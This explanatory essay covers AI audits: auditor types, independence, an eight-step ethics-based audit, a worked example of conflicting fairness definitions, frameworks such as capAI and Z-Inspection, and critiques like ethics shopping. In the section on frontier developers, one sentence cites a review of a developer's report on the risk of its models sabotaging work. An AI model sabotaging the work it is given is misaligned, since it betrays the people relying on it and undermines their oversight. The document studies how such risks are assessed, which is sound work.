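# Third-party and ethics-based AI audits compared with internal and regulator-led audits

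## What is an AI audit, and who can carry it out?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor gathers evidence and compares it with a baseline, which is the set of principles, rules or standards that the organisation under examination (the auditee) ought to meet. The audit ends in a report, whose readers may be the company's board, a regulator, customers or the public. Mökander (2023) points out in *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, that these readers want different things from an audit. A regulator wants to know whether a system is legal, a company wants to catch risks early, and a customer wants to decide whether to deal with the company.

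Mökander sorts baselines, the criteria a system is audited against, into technical specifications, legal requirements and voluntary ethical principles. A compliance audit uses a fixed law, standard or list of criteria. An ethics-based audit uses ethical principles, including ones that go beyond the law. The kinds overlap in practice, since an auditor usually needs statistical tests to show that a system breaks a discrimination law. Audits also differ in breadth. In a narrow audit, the auditor feeds a system inputs and studies the outputs, while a broad audit covers how the company builds, tests and supervises its systems.

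*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the people and organisations in AI auditing, found that audits are so poorly defined that a company's claim to have had one is hard to verify.

### One audit from start to finish

In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) set out an audit procedure that would suit, for example, a lender that uses a model to score loan applicants and approves everyone above a cut-off. They work at BABL AI, an auditing firm, and developed the procedure partly by auditing hiring tools in New York.

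The auditor starts planning by setting the scope, using a questionnaire or interviews to learn what the model does, what data it uses and whether the lender has already tested it for bias. The auditor also needs criteria that a person can check and judge as met or not met. "The model is fair" is too vague for this, so a criterion might instead be "The lender has calculated approval rates by sex and ethnic group, and can show the calculation." Lam and colleagues wrote criteria for hiring tools that could largely apply to lenders too. They cover the statistics, whether someone in the company is accountable for bias risks and has enough influence to change the product, and whether the company has assessed those risks properly.

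The auditor then collects evidence in one of two ways. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the model. In an indirect verification, which Lam and colleagues prefer, the lender runs the tests and submits the results, and the auditor judges whether they are sound. The auditor reads the documents, forms a first opinion, and then checks that the evidence is true, for example by watching the lender's staff repeat a calculation or by going through official logs.

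The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If we instead count only the applicants who receive the lender's lowest interest rate, and the figures are 30% and 15%, the ratio drops to 0.50. The ratio depends on which outcome someone chose to count, so a good auditor asks for the reasons behind that choice. Whether 0.75 amounts to a fault also depends on the baseline.

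A ratio also doesn't show what caused a disparity. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose model charges more in certain parts of town. An auditor can find the pattern by submitting test applications, but needs access to the insurer's systems to find the cause, which is old data from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more reported accidents. The lender's auditor would likewise need to examine the lender's systems to explain the approval rates.

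The last step of an audit is the report. Under the procedure of Lam and colleagues, it shows whether the system met each criterion, gives the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, and explains what was outside the scope. The lender may correct factual errors before publication. The public version can leave out trade secrets but must include enough for readers to understand the result.

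### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many programming problems it solves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or the organisation that runs it, "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for either or both. An audit is a kind of assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence to assure others that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard. If the lender's data scientists measure how well the model predicts defaults, they are doing an evaluation. Their result becomes audit evidence once an auditor examines whether the test was sound and whether the result meets the baseline.

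An impact assessment is a more open-ended study of whom a system might affect and how than an audit is. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, observe that the organisation usually carries out the assessment itself, and that it covers trade-offs an audit tends to leave out. Lam and colleagues add that an assessment typically produces a ranked list of risks, whereas an external audit has to reach a verdict that readers can act on. The distinction is less clear for ethics-based audits. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, surveyed the ethics-based frameworks then available and found that they converged on a procedure built around impact assessment.

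A certificate is a document in which a third party attests that a system or organisation has reached some status. An audit can provide the basis for a certificate, but a company can also audit itself for purely internal purposes. Readers can learn little from a certificate alone about how thoroughly the system or organisation was examined.

### Four types of auditor

The types differ in who appoints the auditor, who pays, who sees the evidence and who reads the report.

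| Type | Who appoints | Who pays | What the auditor sees | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (first-party) | The auditee | The auditee | Potentially everything, including staff and code | Management; seldom anyone outside |
| Second-party | The auditee, or a customer or partner | Whoever commissions it | What the contract allows | The parties to the contract |
| Third-party | The auditee, often because a law or buyer demands it; sometimes the auditor acts uninvited | Often the auditee | Anything from public outputs to internal records | Ideally the public, at least in part |
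| Regulator-led | A public authority | The state, or an auditee under orders to commission a report | What the authority's legal powers reach | The authority, and others if it publishes |

The more access auditors have to a system, the less public their findings tend to be. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a co-author of *Who Audits the Auditors?*, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that companies do not disclose what their internal auditors find, that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, and that the third parties who do publish have the least access. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) also warns that third parties may have to rely on publicly available data.

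A regulator can avoid part of this problem by compelling companies to cooperate. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can require a "skilled person's report" on an online platform, which either Ofcom or the platform commissions. Ofcom can also send authorised people to carry out its own inspections and audits (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024).

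Authors define "second-party", "third-party" and "external" auditors differently, which can mislead a reader who moves between papers. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would class a consulting firm that a lender hires and pays as a second-party auditor, along with the "big four" accounting firms, because it defines a third party as having no contract with the developer. Farley and Lansang would call the same firm an "external" auditor. They keep "third-party" for people who investigate without the company's knowledge or approval, and consider them "hardly auditors at all". Raji and colleagues start from an older convention, in which a second party is a contractual counterparty, such as a government agency buying the software, and a third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged for the audit. They also count inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration as third parties.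 Journalists and academics fall outside the convention, even though they have exposed some of the worst faults.

Much of this disagreement concerns whether a paid auditor can be independent. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee, or if the auditee pays the audit fee but strict safeguards control conflicts of interest. Financial auditors work under the second condition, and it would be odd to adopt a definition that excluded them. It is therefore sensible to define a third-party audit as one by an outside body that is independent of the auditee, though often paid by it. Whether a payment has compromised the auditor can then be investigated case by case.

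Public inspection deserves its own category, since a regulator has powers that a hired firm lacks. Some bodies fall between regulators and hired firms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the European Union's notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to check certain high-risk AI systems before they reach the market.

### Operational independence

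An auditor has to have operational independence, which means working outside the regular chain of command that builds and runs the system. Mökander and colleagues argue that this lowers the risk of collusion and keeps roles clear, so that people can tell who is responsible when a system does harm. Even a lender's own audit department can meet this condition if the head of the credit-model team has no say over what the department examines or concludes.

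Auditing depends on the auditor's independence because most readers of a report cannot rerun the tests and have to rely on the auditor. The report is useful to them only if the auditor would have written an unfavorable one had the facts called for it. People who built a model have an incentive to find it valid. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure at AI developers, where safety teams may have to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date.

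Outside auditors can also lose independence by judging their own work. An auditor who designs and runs the tests must then assess how rigorous they were, which is one reason Lam and colleagues prefer auditors to verify tests that the auditee has run. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Farley and Lansang's hypothetical insurance auditor draws up the plan for repairs, and later audits monitor compliance. If the same auditor carried out those later audits, they would again be judging their own work. The arrangement also fits poorly with a safeguard that Lam and colleagues list, a ban on selling other services to audit clients.

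An auditor can be too distant from the organisation it audits. Mökander, drawing on the accounting scholar Michael Power, notes that audits work best when the two cooperate towards a common goal, even though auditing assumes they are independent of each other. Large organisations handle this tension by dividing the work among management, internal auditors and external auditors.

### From software checks to frontier developers

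Financial auditing in its modern form dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Mökander and colleagues trace software auditing to the 1970s, when computer scientists began studying how to ensure that programs met set standards of function and reliability.

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began a separate tradition in the same decade when they developed the "audit study" to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers present landlords or employers with applicants who differ in race but match in everything that should matter, then compare the responses. In a 2004 example cited by Mökander, fictitious résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names.

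*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) brought this method to internet platforms. One of its examples was SABRE, American Airlines' flight-booking system, which the airline had biased towards its own flights. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage. In 1984 US regulators ordered that the ranking criteria be disclosed to anyone who asked.

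Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosing code would settle much today, because a program's behaviour depends on the data it receives. They compared five designs: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries ("scraping"), creating fake users ("sock puppets"), and recruiting many real people as testers. They thought recruiting testers was the most promising, partly because automated queries and fake accounts risked breaking US computer-misuse law. They also expected powerful companies to resist. An uninvited auditor without access to the lender's code might still recruit volunteers to submit matched applications.

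Commercial auditing grew alongside this adversarial work. By 2021, accounting firms such as PwC and Deloitte and start-ups such as ORCAA were developing tools to help clients verify claims about their systems. Professional firms aim to produce comfort, in Power's phrase, while activist researchers try to expose harm.

With large language models, it became less clear what to audit, since one model may underlie thousands of products. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed coordinated audits of the developer's governance, the model and the applications built on it. Brundage and colleagues went further for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They want auditors to examine the whole company, with deep access to non-public information, and they use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits by how much confidence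 each justifies.

Auditing in the full sense used by Brundage and colleagues did not yet exist in December 2025. Most evaluators could see only a system's inputs and outputs, which is called black-box access. Brundage and colleagues did count one review by the research organisation METR among the first audits at the lowest level, AAL-1. METR had examined a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, so this is partly a judgement on their own organisation's work.

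*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) found that policymakers and companies use "third-party" for very different arrangements. Some want independent audits of particular uses of AI. Others want private assessors, often called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify models. Others favour a single testing body, government approval before release, or outside assessors embedded within AI companies.

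### What "effective" could mean

An audit could be considered effective if it finds real faults, reports them truthfully, gets them fixed, or gives outsiders justified confidence. It can do some of these without doing the others. A company may find and fix a fault through a confidential internal audit without telling the public. A researcher using matched loan applications may expose discrimination but be unable to stop it.

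An audit can miss faults it doesn't test for. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers showed large gaps in commercial systems, NIST measured these differences too, and found that some software misidentified Asian and African American people as much as 100 times as often as it did white men. Raji and colleagues count the earlier omission as an audit failure, although NIST is a public body with no product to defend.

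Even a well-conducted audit can be reported misleadingly. Farley and Lansang cite HireVue, a hiring-software company that released selected findings from an audit whose scope was already limited. The public needs to know what the auditor found, what they did not examine, and who decided what to publish.

Auditors usually cannot order a company to fix the problems they find. Raji and colleagues warn that companies could ignore the results. But Brundage and colleagues report that developers addressed safety problems that the British and American government AI institutes had found in pre-release tests.

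Confidence is the hardest of the four to judge, because a weak audit can produce a lot of it. Using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sound is known as audit-washing. The word "justified" excludes confidence gained this way, and it also means that a damning report should lower confidence. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The company was meanwhile facing legal action over its face data. Even if the accuracy figure was right, it gave no reason for confidence in how the company had obtained that data.

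## How is an ethics-based audit carried out?

By 2021 more than 75 governments, companies, universities and other organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI. The guidelines were voluntary, and few organisations had a way to show whether they followed them. Ethics-based auditing is one way to do this, and its supporters expect it to catch harm early and build trust.

Mökander and colleagues define an ethics-based audit as a structured check of how an entity behaves or has behaved against "relevant principles or norms". The entity can be a person, a department or a technical system. They prefer "ethics-based" to "ethical" because the term refers to the baseline for the audit, not to the auditor's conduct. They also call the method "post-compliance", since a system that fully complies with the law can still fail the audit.

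They do not prescribe a baseline. An organisation may adopt a public set of principles, such as the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, or write its own, as long as the principles are coherent and it can justify them. Most published guidelines converge on five principles, according to a comparison by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that Mökander and colleagues cite. For a tool that screens job applicants, they would mean roughly the following:

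- Beneficence: the tool should do some good, such as helping suitable people find work.
- Non-maleficence: it should not cause harm, for example by leaking applicants' personal details.
- Autonomy: people should keep control over important decisions, so a recruiter should be able to overrule the tool.
- Justice: it should treat applicants fairly and not discriminate.
- Explicability: applicants should be able to find out how the tool reached its result and who is responsible for it.

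Much of the work in an ethics-based audit is turning principles such as justice into criteria that auditors can check, because two honest auditors could otherwise interpret "justice" differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

### The eight steps

According to Mökander and colleagues, the Information Accountability Foundation (IAF), a policy research group, summarised the usual procedure in eight steps. The IAF also wrote a model assessment for Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD) as part of a project with about 20 local businesses. The PCPD's *Data Stewardship Accountability, Data Impact Assessments and Oversight Models* contains the questions a company should answer.

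The eight-step summary doesn't assign the work to anyone. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, fill much of this gap with a 40-item protocol for companies preparing for the EU's AI Act. It names the person who should answer each item and the evidence that person should supply. A company with a hiring tool might go through the steps like this:

1. Describe the system's purpose. The project manager works from the business plan and the technical specification, and writes a short statement of what the tool is for. The PCPD questions also cover whether the tool extends an earlier project and who has the final say over it. "To find people who will do the job well" and "to cut recruiters' workload" are different purposes, and they call for different tests.

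2. Define the criteria. The inputs are the company's principles and any laws or industry codes that apply. A senior manager answers for the principles, and the project manager turns them into testable requirements, such as a limit on the gap between two groups' pass rates. The resulting document is a list of criteria with thresholds. *capAI* recommends setting measures of success before development starts, because staff under pressure to finish may otherwise pick measures that their system happens to meet.

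3. Disclose the process. The project manager lists the data, where it came from and everyone who handles it, including the vendor if the company bought the tool. This produces a data inventory. The PCPD questions ask for details such as whether the sources are reliable and whether any of the data is itself a prediction, like a score. Missing data matters too. If the company never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, perhaps to protect their privacy, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the tool treats groups differently.

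4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment. Data scientists supply records of who passed and who didn't, and the auditor can also interview applicants and recruiters. Software such as FairVis helps by searching the results for subgroups that fare badly. The output is an impact assessment. *capAI* has a separate item for environmental impact, since some AI systems use enormous amounts of computing power.

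5. Evaluate whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Management makes this decision, using the impact assessment and the list of planned safeguards, and records it with reasons. The PCPD model includes a "heat map" based on how significant each effect is, how likely it is and how well the company's controls work. Such a map can make the decision look more exact than it is. Someone still has to judge how many wrongly rejected applicants a faster process is worth.

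6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent the system is. Data scientists test the tool on applications that it has not processed before, including unusual ones, and look for patterns in its mistakes. They write a test report that also explains how the team dealt with the main failures. It is odd that this step comes after the decision in step 5, because management can hardly weigh the risks without knowing how reliable the tool is. A sensible auditor would ask for the test report first.

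7. Document the results. The auditor takes the earlier documents, checks them and writes the audit report. Mökander and colleagues distinguish here between traceability and transparency. A later investigator must be able to trace who decided what, but the company need not publish the whole file, which may contain personal data or trade secrets.

8. Review the system periodically. The product owner monitors the tool and collects complaints, and the senior manager sets the date of the next review. The documents are a review schedule and, in time, an updated assessment. The company should also look again whenever the tool's scope changes, for example if it starts screening for a different kind of job.

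A company could do nearly all of this alone, and the result would be an impact assessment. The auditor adds verification. According to Mökander and colleagues, the auditor must check the company's claims about its systems and processes, and make sure that the records could be used to answer a later inquiry from an authority or a rejected applicant. Management remains responsible for making the system ethically sound.

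Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, also expect the auditor to make sure the right questions have been raised. Many of these concern the organisation more than the software. In a companion paper, Mökander and colleagues list eleven points at which an audit should prompt people to think about ethics and record their conclusions, including staff training, whistleblowing channels and rewards. If the hiring team earns bonuses only for cutting recruiters' hours, the company's fairness statement probably won't have much effect on the tool.

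### Functionality, code and impact audits

An auditor can examine a system's purpose, its workings or its effects. A functionality audit covers the purpose and the reasoning behind the system's decisions. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit measures how the system's outputs affect people, how seriously and how often.

Suppose an impact audit of the hiring tool finds that applicants from one group pass much less often than others. A code audit might then show that the tool deducts points for breaks in employment, which are more common in that group. Whether the deduction is a fault depends on whether unbroken employment matters for the job, which the functionality audit would assess.

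Mökander and colleagues want auditors to combine all of these. They point out that most serious errors in automated systems come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. An auditor who read only the code would miss a flawed requirement that the program correctly implemented.

Code audits have also become less informative, because a neural network's logic lies in a huge number of learned values rather than in hand-written rules that an auditor can read. *Auditing large language models* therefore uses the broader term "model audit". For a neural network, this means examining how the developer designed the model, what data it learned from and how it performs on tests. Some software can estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, but the estimates may miss proxies, such as a postcode that may provide much of the same information as an applicant's ethnicity even when the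 tool never receives the ethnicity itself.

Impact audits have to continue after launch. Before launch, the auditor can only use simulations, trials and plausible scenarios, and real applicants may differ from the ones in the test data.

### When two definitions of fairness disagree

Suppose the hiring tool has screened 400 applicants in each of two groups. Group A has 200 qualified applicants and group B has 100. In both groups, the tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the rest.

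| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 160 | 80 |
| Other applicants who pass | 20 | 30 |
| Total who pass | 180 | 110 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 89% | 73% |

The impact ratio is 0.275 / 0.45 = 0.61. The tool is clearly unfair to group B under demographic parity, a definition of fairness that requires equal selection rates. It is fair under equality of opportunity, which requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whatever their group, because that chance is 80% in both groups. A recruiter also has more reason to doubt that a successful applicant from group B is qualified (last row of the table), even though the tool's pass rates for qualified and unqualified applicants are the same in both groups.

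Better programming would not remove the conflict. Call the qualified share of a group q, the pass rate of qualified applicants t and the pass rate of the others f. The group's selection rate is then q × t + (1 − q) × f. If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is:

(q of group A − q of group B) × (t − f) = (0.50 − 0.25) × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.175

This is the gap of 17.5 percentage points in the table. It disappears only if the groups have equal shares of qualified applicants, or if t equals f, in which case the tool can't distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones. A flawless tool would pass every qualified applicant and nobody else, so it would select 50% of group A and 25% of group B. Its impact ratio would be 0.50, worse than that of the flawed tool.

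The company could equalise the selection rates by passing 70 more people from group B. But the tool has rejected only 20 qualified people in that group, so at least 50 of those 70 would be unqualified. Setting a different pass mark for each group could also break discrimination law. *capAI* mentions the similar case of car insurance, where insurers may not use gender to set premiums even though women are safer drivers.

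The auditor should first check whom the company counted as "qualified", because the favourable result depends on it. The company may have counted people who resembled employees whom managers had rated highly, but such ratings are a proxy for ability and may be biased. Floridi and colleagues warn about the same problem in criminal justice, where a tool meant to predict danger to the public may instead predict who will be arrested. Suppose that 50 of the 300 "unqualified" people in group B could in fact do the job, and that the tool passed 10% of them, as it did the others. Group B would then have 150 qualified applicants, of whom 85 (57%) passed, compared with 80% in group A, and the tool would fail on both definitions.

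The auditor would also ask:

- Why does group B have fewer qualified applicants? The job advertisement may have reached the wrong people, or the company may demand a degree that the work doesn't require.
- Which definition of fairness did the company choose, who approved it, and did they choose it before they saw the results?
- How did the company screen applicants before, and was that any fairer? Mökander and colleagues argue that nobody can call a system's output biased without some knowledge of the alternatives.
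- Did anyone consult applicants from both groups?
- Does the law require a particular measure? New York City's hiring-audit law, for example, relies on impact ratios.

The audit file should contain both results, the definitions the company considered, the one it chose, its reasons and the name of the person responsible. Mökander and colleagues care less about which definition a company applies than about whether it states and justifies its choice publicly. They think it naive to expect people to settle the philosophy of fairness before using automated systems. Mökander and Floridi accept imperfect solutions that are "at least publicly defensible".

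This standard is realistic but lenient, because a company could run several fairness tests, choose one that its tool passes and write a justification afterwards. The date it chose the criterion is therefore important evidence.

The auditor's recommendations depend on that criterion. If the company committed to equality of opportunity, the tool meets it, provided the label "qualified" is sound. The auditor could recommend that experienced recruiters reassess a sample of applications without knowing which group each came from, that the company advertise more widely, and that it publish the 0.61 alongside the 80%. If the company instead promised an impact ratio of at least 0.80, the tool fails. Management must then change the tool or the way it recruits, publicly revise the promise and give reasons, or stop using the tool. If the company promised only to be "fair", the auditor has nothing definite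 to test and should send management back to step 2, because choosing a definition is a value judgement that management, not the auditor, should make and defend.

### capAI, Z-Inspection, CertifAIEd and the three-layer scheme

Ethics-based auditing has several organised versions, which differ in who carries out the audit, how fixed the criteria are and what the auditee receives at the end.

capAI is mainly a guide for companies that assess their own systems, although an outside auditor can use it too. Floridi and colleagues wrote it for the draft AI Act, under which the providers of most high-risk systems could check their own compliance. Since the final law differs from the draft, completing the protocol does not guarantee compliance today. The 40 items follow a system from design through development, evaluation and operation to retirement. Legal compliance and technical robustness come first,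 and ethical assessment builds on them. The company ends up with a confidential review protocol, a datasheet for the EU's public database and, if it wishes, a scorecard for customers.

Most of the items in *capAI* record whether staff did something, such as assessing the system against values the company chose itself. The company could complete the item on protected characteristics by reporting the impact ratio of 0.61, but the protocol gives no way to judge whether 0.61 is acceptable. The scorecard contains even less information. In the sample, an invented company lists fairness among its values and discloses that its system uses customers' gender and age, but gives no results from any fairness test. Floridi and colleagues do suggest adding a numerical risk score.

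IEEE, the international engineering association, runs a certification programme called CertifAIEd that puts more weight on outside judgement. After an opening phase, "ethics profiling" determines how much ethical risk the system carries and which criteria apply. The evidence is then assessed, and a successful product receives a certification mark. IEEE trains and authorises the assessors, who can also support the certifiers.

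The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and IEEE allows them to be adapted to particular industries. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) bases the bias criteria on an analysis of what encourages and what inhibits harmful bias. None of the four headings corresponds directly to beneficence, so it is less obvious where an assessor would ask whether a system is worth having at all. IEEE certifies individual professionals under the same name as products, so customers should check what a mark covers.

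Z-Inspection, developed by the computer scientist Roberto Zicari and colleagues, is closer to a structured discussion. A team from different fields, such as law, ethics, engineering and medicine, examines one system in the setting where people use it. The team first checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees on the scope. It then works through scenarios of how people use the system, looks for ethical tensions and relates them to the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Finally, it discusses the tensions with those responsible for the system and makes recommendations. A team like this would probably handle the dispute over the hiring tool better than a checklist, because it could ask why the groups differ and what applicants think. However, the process needs a lot of expert time, and its findings are hard to compare across systems.

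All these methods work best when a system has a definite purpose. A large language model can screen job applications, write software or answer medical questions, and its developer can't foresee every use. *Auditing large language models* therefore divides auditing into three layers, with independent auditors at each.

In the governance audit, auditors review the developer's management and risk controls, establish who is responsible for what, and record how the developer built the model. They need access to staff, documents and facilities. Their full report goes to the developer's management and directors and usually stays confidential, although regulators and companies that build on the model may receive parts of it.

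The model audit takes place after initial training and before release. The auditors examine the training data and test characteristics that are likely to matter in many uses, such as performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract private information from the model. One of the suggested tests, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions on 38 subjects. A high score on it would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field, and tests of this kind soon become outdated. The audit produces a description of the model's limits for the companies that will build on it.

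The application audit covers a particular product that uses the model, such as a hiring tool. It has two parts. In the functionality audit, auditors check that the product's purpose is legal and ethical and that the product suits the model's intended uses and known limits. In the impact audit, they measure how the product affects people before and after launch. They can do much of this by studying inputs and outputs. Auditors would find the 0.61 only at this layer, because it depends on the job, the applicants and the company's idea of "qualified". A model audit could at most find biases in the training data that might contribute to it.

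The application auditors are supposed to check whether the hiring company took account of the limits found in the model audit. Their results go back to the developer, and the governance auditors check whether the developer acts on such feedback. The scheme would make governance and model audits compulsory for language model developers and use application audits more selectively. Using application audits selectively is questionable for hiring, because a company could build an unfair tool on a model that had passed both compulsory audits.

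The similarities between these methods are weaker evidence of agreement than they may seem, because Floridi and Mökander helped write capAI, the three-layer scheme and the definition of ethics-based auditing.

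## Why is an ethics-based audit said to work better?

Mökander, Floridi and their co-authors have made the fullest case for ethics-based auditing. Their argument amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system can obey the law and still do wrong.
2. Fixed rules lag behind technology, and systems that learn keep changing after someone has checked them.
3. Which values matter, and how they conflict, depends on what a system is for.
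4. Therefore an audit should test a system against ethical principles, and should prompt the people responsible for it to think about what it ought to do.

Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, gives examples of choices the law does not settle. It may be better not to fully automate a medical procedure, even where full automation is legal, and a company in the gig economy might offer better working conditions than the law requires. Sometimes there is no law yet, as with experimental augmented reality products.

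The best-known scandals support the first premise less than one might expect. Mökander begins his doctoral thesis (2023) with three of them: a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women, and Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data to target voters. By his account, all three violated regulations as well as public trust, so a competent legal audit might have caught them.

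The second premise is partly about where moral judgement takes place. A recruiter applying a rule can notice an absurd result and make an exception. Mökander and colleagues point out that once a company automates the decision, the developers' interpretation of the rule is built into the system. The same program may also screen applicants at many companies. Developers therefore need to deliberate while they design the system, when there may be no specific rule to consult.

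Mökander and colleagues illustrate the third premise in a companion paper by comparing two systems. Accuracy may matter most when a system diagnoses skin cancer, but data protection may reasonably limit how precisely a social media platform can target advertisements.

Only this last premise is a reason to prefer broad principles to a longer list of rules, because a detailed technical standard, revised every year, would also go beyond the law and could keep up with new products.

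### Six advantages and seven criteria

Mökander and colleagues claim that ethics-based auditing has six advantages, and they set seven criteria an audit should meet to achieve them. Several of the advantages depend on the same mechanism.

| What the audit does | Claimed advantages | Criteria for success |
|---|---|---|
| Records decisions and who made them | Makes it easier to assign responsibility; raises public trust, because people can learn why a decision was reached and contest it | Traceable, accountable |
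| Measures effects and reports them to the designers | Gives executives and legislators better information; relieves suffering by anticipating harm | Continuous, driving redesign |
| Makes people discuss values in context | Lets an organisation suit its principles to its sector and country | Holistic, strategic, dialectic |
| Gives an authorised auditor access to confidential material | Balances conflicting interests, such as a customer's wish for an explanation and a company's trade secrets | None in particular |

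An audit is traceable if it records who decided what, and accountable if unethical behaviour leads to proportionate sanctions. Mökander and colleagues propose revoking the licences of both the auditor and the system's owner when a system fails, to discourage auditors from being too easy on their clients. This seems hard to apply in a voluntary scheme, which has no licences to revoke.

An auditor who finds harm can suggest that the developers reweight the input data, replace the model or restrict what it may produce, or adjust its results afterwards. Monitoring has to continue after launch, and its findings have to reach the developers in time for the next version.

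A holistic audit looks at the people and organisation around a system as well as the software, and compares the system with the available alternatives. An audit is strategic if the company's policies and rewards support its stated values, and dialectic if the auditor and the auditee work through the questions together. Mökander and colleagues say that ethics-based auditing offers guidance for working through ethical questions rather than a set of answers.

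Of the claimed benefits of ethics-based auditing, only the discussion of values requires an ethical baseline. A safety audit can also keep records, report faults and protect trade secrets. In his thesis, Mökander bases the promise of ethics-based auditing on three ideas: that regular and transparent procedures improve governance, that attention to design prevents harm, and that an independent auditor is more objective. All three also apply to a legal audit. Much of the claimed advantage therefore comes from auditing in general, and what the ethical baseline adds is harder to measure.

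The authors describe the advantages as potential and the criteria as aspirational. In 2023 Mökander wrote that empirical research had not yet substantiated the benefits of ethics-based auditing. He tried to narrow that gap with a study of AstraZeneca, the drug company that funded his doctorate.

### The baseline and the auditor are separate choices

These arguments don't show that the auditor should come from outside the organisation. Mökander and colleagues say the auditor can be a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit within the organisation, as long as it has operational independence. A bank could ask its own audit department to test a credit model against ethical principles, or hire an outside firm to check only that the model complies with the law.

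Some of the claimed advantages depend on who the auditor is. A company can let an authorised outsider examine a trade secret without publishing it, which gives the public some assurance that an internal report would not provide. But discussion of values may work better inside the company. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that internal audits are better at getting the people who build a system to reflect on ethics.

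Mökander and colleagues doubt the objectivity of internal auditors and professional service firms. They consider creating a regulatory body to oversee auditors and system owners more plausible, and compare it to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Mökander and Floridi want governments to keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions and authorise independent agencies to conduct audits. These arguments are about institutions and would apply just as well to audits that only check compliance with the law.

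### Are principles too vague to fail?

An audit has little point if no system could fail it. Ratti and Graves point out that even if a company and its auditor agree on what a principle means, it is unclear what the auditor would have to find in an algorithm to show that it embodies the principle.

Published guidelines overlap less than their supporters suggest. A comparison of 84 documents found agreement on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025). This list omits beneficence and autonomy, two of the five principles that Mökander and colleagues cite. An auditor who used it might never check whether a system does any good or whether people can overrule it.

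The usual reply to the objection that ethical principles are vague is that auditors should turn them into testable criteria before they begin. How well they can do this depends on what they are auditing. Pinacho-Davidson (2026), in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, considers how far an auditor can check each of five principles in a developer's governance, in its model and in an application built on the model. For beneficence, the auditor of a developer can examine little more than its mission and intentions. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a clear answer, but once a hospital or bank uses it for a specific purpose, the auditor can observe whether it does any good. Justice is also easier to check in an application, which affects actual groups of people, than in a model, where tests are partly hypothetical. This assessment is based on reasoning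 rather than trial audits, but it suggests that the vagueness objection is strongest for general-purpose models.

*Ethics Testing* (2026) proposes deriving test criteria from 17 principles taken from a review of guidelines. Its precedent is fairness testing, which researchers already do widely and which uses types of discrimination, such as gender bias, as criteria. The paper calls for similar testing of other principles. The precedent is some evidence that criteria can be derived for those principles, but not that auditors already have the criteria they need.

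If a company defines "justice" as "an impact ratio of at least 0.80", its system can fail the audit. But the audit is then close to a compliance audit against a private standard, and whoever chose 0.80 has already made the main ethical decision.

### Ethics shopping and bluewashing

If an organisation may choose its own principles, it can choose ones it already follows. Floridi calls this ethics shopping, which means selecting or adapting principles to justify existing behaviour instead of improving it to meet a public standard. For example, the company behind a video app designed to keep teenagers watching could adopt principles about creativity and free expression, leave out wellbeing, and pass an honest audit.

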